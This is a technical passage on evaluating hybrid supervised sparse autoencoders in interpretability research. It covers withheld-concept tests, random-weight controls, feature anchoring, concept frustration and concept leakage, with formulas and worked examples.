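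Controls on untrained models test the search more directly. The researcher randomizes the network's weights, then trains the hybrid and DAS again with the same pairs and the same predicted answers. The randomized network has no mechanism for the task, so any accuracy above the random-direction level comes from fitting. If a hybrid scored 0.70 on the real model and 0.65 on the randomized one, its 0.70 would be poor evidence of localization, even if DAS scored no higher. This control matters more for a hybrid than for DAS because the hybrid also adapts its encoder and decoder to the activations. The researcher has to retrain the whole dictionary, since a hybrid that kept the original SAE would fail on the randomized model simply because its inputs had changed.

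## Testing whether the unlabelled latents still discover features

A hybrid that matched DAS on every labelled variable could still be a poor substitute for an SAE. Its slots and free latents share one reconstruction, so supervising the slots changes what the free latents learn. The free latents still discover features if they recover as many unlabelled concepts as an ordinary SAE of equal width, while the whole dictionary reconstructs activations as accurately and as sparsely. The count of recovered concepts should exclude the slots, but the reconstruction error should include them, because training does not reward the free latents for duplicating what a slot already contributes.

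### Why reconstruction error is not enough

Suppose an activation contains two features, along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each either absent or present at strength 1. A dictionary with latents along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs every input exactly, yet all three directions are at least 45 degrees from both features. This dictionary's L1 penalty is 1.41 whenever any feature is present. The correct dictionary's penalty is 1 for a single feature and 2 for both, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss if the features occur together on more than about 41% of those inputs.

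*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a solution can have almost no reconstruction error and still recover no true features.

Trained SAEs do end up in such solutions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while a top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE architectures explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered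 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

Some standard alternatives to reconstruction error are not much harder to do well on. On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baseline SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. The baselines scored about as well as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A hybrid's free latents could therefore score well on such tests without having learned much.

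### The withheld-concept test

A more direct test hides some of the labels the researcher already has.

1. Collect a set of concepts that the model is known to represent, both common and rare, and label every text for all of them.
2. Assign half of the concepts to slots at random and withhold the labels of the other half.
3. Train the hybrid, and train an ordinary SAE with the same width, sparsity, data and starting weights.
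4. For each withheld concept, find the free latent that matches it best on one set of texts.
5. Score that latent on different texts, and count the concept as recovered if the F1 score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.
6. Swap the two halves and repeat, using several random seeds.

Steps 4 and 5 need separate texts because the best of several thousand latents will match almost any label fairly well by chance. An SAE with frozen random directions should go through the same steps to show how many concepts a dictionary can appear to recover without learning its directions.

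The test also needs a careful definition of recovery. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and distinguishes detecting a concept from separating it. A group of latents detects a concept if all of them are active on every example of it. Latents that are always on meet this condition trivially. To separate the concept, the group must also have at least one latent off for every other input. F1 measures how close a latent comes to separation.

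Zhang and colleagues combine latents by requiring all of them to be active, which helps when each latent responds to several concepts. If splitting or absorption has spread a concept over several latents, the rule needs to require only that at least one of them is active. Under either rule, both dictionaries should get the same small number of latents per concept.

Here is an invented result. Of 20 concepts, 10 receive labels. The hybrid's free latents recover 6 of the 10 withheld concepts, and the ordinary SAE recovers 7. If the hybrid's six are among the SAE's seven, the entire difference is one concept, which is no evidence that supervision did harm. It is not evidence that supervision was harmless either. Treating the two counts as independent, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of

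$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{10}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}}\approx 0.21,$$

or 21 points. The data are compatible with the hybrid losing half of all such concepts, and also with it gaining some. A 10-point gap would reach two standard errors only with about 180 withheld concepts, though fewer would do if the dictionaries mostly succeed and fail on the same ones.

The result rules out a collapse in feature discovery, provided the random control does much worse. If the control recovered five concepts, neither trained dictionary would give much evidence of discovery.

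Random seeds add more noise. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same SAE can find very different concepts when trained from different seeds. If five ordinary SAEs recovered 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 concepts, a hybrid that recovered 6 would be unremarkable. Running more seeds averages out this variation, but it doesn't make ten concepts more representative of all the others.

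Nobody appears to have published such a test of a language-model hybrid. The only evidence for Concept-SAE's 36 free tokens, which come from image models, is hand-picked examples. The closest experiments use artificial data or very small networks.

### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues ran something close to a withheld-concept test on artificial data. Their method, feature anchoring, pulls a few latents towards directions that are already known. For an SAE with $m$ anchors $a_i$, the loss is

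$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_{\text{anchor}} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(\lVert U_i-a_i\rVert_2^2+\lVert D_i-a_i\rVert_2^2\Bigr),$$

where $U_i$ is a latent's encoder row and $D_i$ its decoder direction. Unlike G-SAE's conditioning loss, this supervises what a latent writes as well as what activates it. It needs no labels during training, but somebody must find the directions first.

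The benchmark has 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. Tang and colleagues anchored 100 features and measured recovery only on the rest. A feature counts as recovered if its similarity to some encoder direction is above 0.95.

| Dictionary | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% |
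| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% |

So anchoring a tenth of the features did not make the unlabelled latents worse at finding the rest, and in three architectures it helped slightly. Tang and colleagues explain this by saying that each fixed latent rules out some of the wrong solutions. Feature occlusion may be another reason, since SAEs could detect subjects' names once the stronger indirect-object vectors were removed.

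The benefit of anchors depends on how hard the problem is. With only 32 active latents per input, top-k SAEs recovered every feature with or without anchors, and with 64 the anchored version did slightly worse (93.4% against 93.9%). The results for ReLU SAEs are unreliable. In a separate experiment with the same number of features, the paper reports 85.5% recovery with anchors but an average best similarity of 0.292. These figures cannot both be right, because if 85.5% of features had a similarity above 0.95, the average would be above 0.8.

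This is also the easiest case for supervision. The anchors are exactly correct, and the features occur independently, so there are no correlated features for an anchored latent to pick up.

Tang and colleagues also tried real image activations from CLIP, using the average activation of each ImageNet class as a stand-in for a true feature. With 30 anchors, recovery rose from 0% to about 24% in all three architectures they tested. Thirty anchors could directly match only 3% of the 1,000 classes, but they may account for more of the recovery than that, because the formula for the anchors doesn't subtract the average over all images. The class averages therefore share a common component, and an anchor for one dog breed may lie very close to the averages for several others. The three architectures' near-identical scores would fit this explanation. Subtracting the overall mean first, as the supervised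 feature dictionary does, would give a cleaner test.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Labels on a tiny share of the data can also fix a concept's place. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders to compress colours into four or five numbers and reserved one direction for red. These are dense autoencoders, not SAEs, and they scale each compressed vector $\hat z$ to length 1. For a batch of $B$ colours, the basic loss is

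$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda_{\text{sep}}}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j)^{100}+\lambda_{\text{red}}\,(1-\hat z\cdot v_{\text{red}}).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The separation term spreads the colours out but acts almost only on near-duplicates, since its penalty is 0.37 at a similarity of 0.99 and about 0.00003 at 0.9. The anchor term pulls only the examples labelled red towards the fixed direction $v_{\text{red}}$. In some runs, another term pulled vivid colours towards a chosen plane.

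About 83 of 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had the red label. The labels were also noisy, and pure red received one only 8% of the time. The unlabelled colours settled around the anchor, and the vivid colours formed a colour wheel where they had a plane to lie in. The model still reconstructed every colour in the published comparison almost perfectly. When Fraser and Wielopolski removed the red component from the compressed vector, the error for red rose by 0.28, while the errors for lime, cyan, purple and the greys did not change.

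Deleting the weights of the red dimension had a different effect, raising the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. Cyan, the opposite of red, had settled at the negative end of the same axis, where the milder edit did nothing. The follow-up post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* explains that nothing in the loss had kept other colours out of that dimension.

The remedy was a repulsion term that pushes all samples away from the red dimension early in training, before the anchor term pulls red back in. With this term and a fifth dimension, deleting the red dimension left cyan intact. These results come from one model, chosen from 60 runs for its selectivity. Across all 60, deletion was less consistent than the milder edit. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed loss weights that worked, so they varied the weights during training.

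An SAE latent cannot go negative, so it could not represent cyan in quite this way, but it could still respond to a second concept when its own is absent. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether unlabelled latents discover features. It shows that unlabelled colours can still be reconstructed, but four dimensions are more than enough to reconstruct data that has only three, so this doesn't show that each colour has its own latent.

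### Concept frustration

The withheld-concept test can only look for concepts that somebody has labelled. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sign that the list is missing a concept, even one nobody has named. In its example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but digging down brings the traveller closer to both. This contradicts the relation the traveller expects between the two known concepts, which is a sign that another concept, depth, is missing from the list.

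To detect this, Parisini and colleagues train a concept bottleneck, which gives a direction for each known concept, and an SAE, which gives directions without labels. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two known directions, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to SAE direction $j$. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}S_{2j}).$$

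If two known concepts have a similarity of −0.6 with each other, and the unlabelled direction has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with them, the product of the direction's two similarities is +0.2, which has the opposite sign to −0.6. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest such product over all SAE directions, so this pair scores 0.2 if no other direction conflicts more.

Ordinary similarity between directions did not detect the conflict, so the method weights directions by their relevance to a task. It trains an unrestricted classifier on the task and takes the gradient $g$ of the classifier's output score on inputs where its predicted probability $p$ is far from 0 and 1. It then replaces the usual dot product $q^\top d$ with $q^\top \bar F d$, where $\bar F$ is the average of $p(1-p)\,gg^\top$. The classifier has to be non-linear because a linear one has the same $g$ everywhere,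 which would make every similarity exactly 1 or −1. The signs would then always agree, and the score would always be zero.

In 50 simulations of each geometry, the weighted score was higher for the round Earth than for the flat one ($p = 0.005$), while the unweighted score did not clearly differ ($p = 0.12$). Two tests used real data. In headlines labelled for sarcasm, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but emotional intensity rises with both. In photographs of gulls and terns, wing pattern conflicts with back colour and body shape in a similar way. In both cases, adding the third concept to the supervised list lowered the frustration between the other two.

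The evidence on real data is weak. Both $p$-values were 0.049, from ten training runs with overlapping data, and Parisini and colleagues chose the conflicting concept in advance instead of using the score to find it. In a hybrid, the slots could supply the known directions and the free latents could supply the others. The most frustrating free latent would then be a candidate for a new label. But with thousands of free latents, some will conflict with any pair by chance, so only a comparison between dictionaries of the same size would be very informative. The score would also miss any concept unrelated to the known ones.

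### How supervision can harm discovery

If a hybrid recovers fewer withheld concepts, one possible cause is that labelled concepts leak into the free latents. In a top-k SAE, each active latent that duplicates a slot takes a place that another feature could have used. A classifier trained to predict the labelled concept from the free latents alone can measure this leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that such estimates depend on the classifier, and that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. If leakage is the cause, many free latents will match labelled concepts, and allowing more active latents should recover some of the withheld ones.

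Work on concept bottlenecks uses "leakage" for extra information inside the concept scores themselves. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model hides the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male". Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For a concept with true label $c_i$ and predicted score $\hat c_i$, and a task answer $y$ with entropy $H(y)$, the concepts-task leakage is

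$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\Bigr).$$

If the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and the true label gives 0.20 bits of information about it while the predicted score gives 0.35, then the leakage is 0.15. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

This problem may not show up in accuracy at all. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues trained two models that both predicted the concepts and the answer perfectly on a set of simple shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was unaffected. The other model's accuracy was 67 points below what a classifier trained on the true concepts could reach, because it had relied on the extra information.

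A low score isn't always a good sign, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored near zero only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A hybrid could similarly bypass its concepts through its free latents, so it needs the classifier test as well.

Replacing $y$ in the formula with a withheld concept gives a check for whether slots take up correlated concepts. Suppose "formal" has a slot and "legal" is withheld. Legal texts are usually formal, so the "formal" label carries some information about "legal". If the slot's value carries much more, the slot has partly become a latent for legal text, and there is less need for the free latents to represent it. The losses would then be mainly among withheld concepts that correlate with labelled ones. Another check is whether the slot is active on legal texts that are not formal.

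A poor concept list can cause several problems. If the model does not represent a listed concept, that concept's slot may fit the training labels by combining features that happen to correlate with them, and then do badly on new texts. If the list contains near-synonyms, several slots are used for one direction. If the list omits something the task depends on, a bottleneck tends to encode it in the listed concepts, which raises their concepts-task leakage. A hybrid's free latents can hold the missing concept instead, so the first two problems probably matter more for hybrids.

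If reconstruction error rises with the supervision weight $\mu$, the concept list may be bad, but the rise doesn't prove it, because AlignSAE's reconstruction also depended on whether training began from an unlabelled SAE. Two more training runs can narrow down the cause. One shuffles the labels to measure how many withheld concepts the hybrid loses just because some latents are no longer free. The other replaces the suspect concepts with ones that an ordinary SAE already represents well. If the hybrid recovers more withheld concepts only with the new list, the original list was probably the cause.
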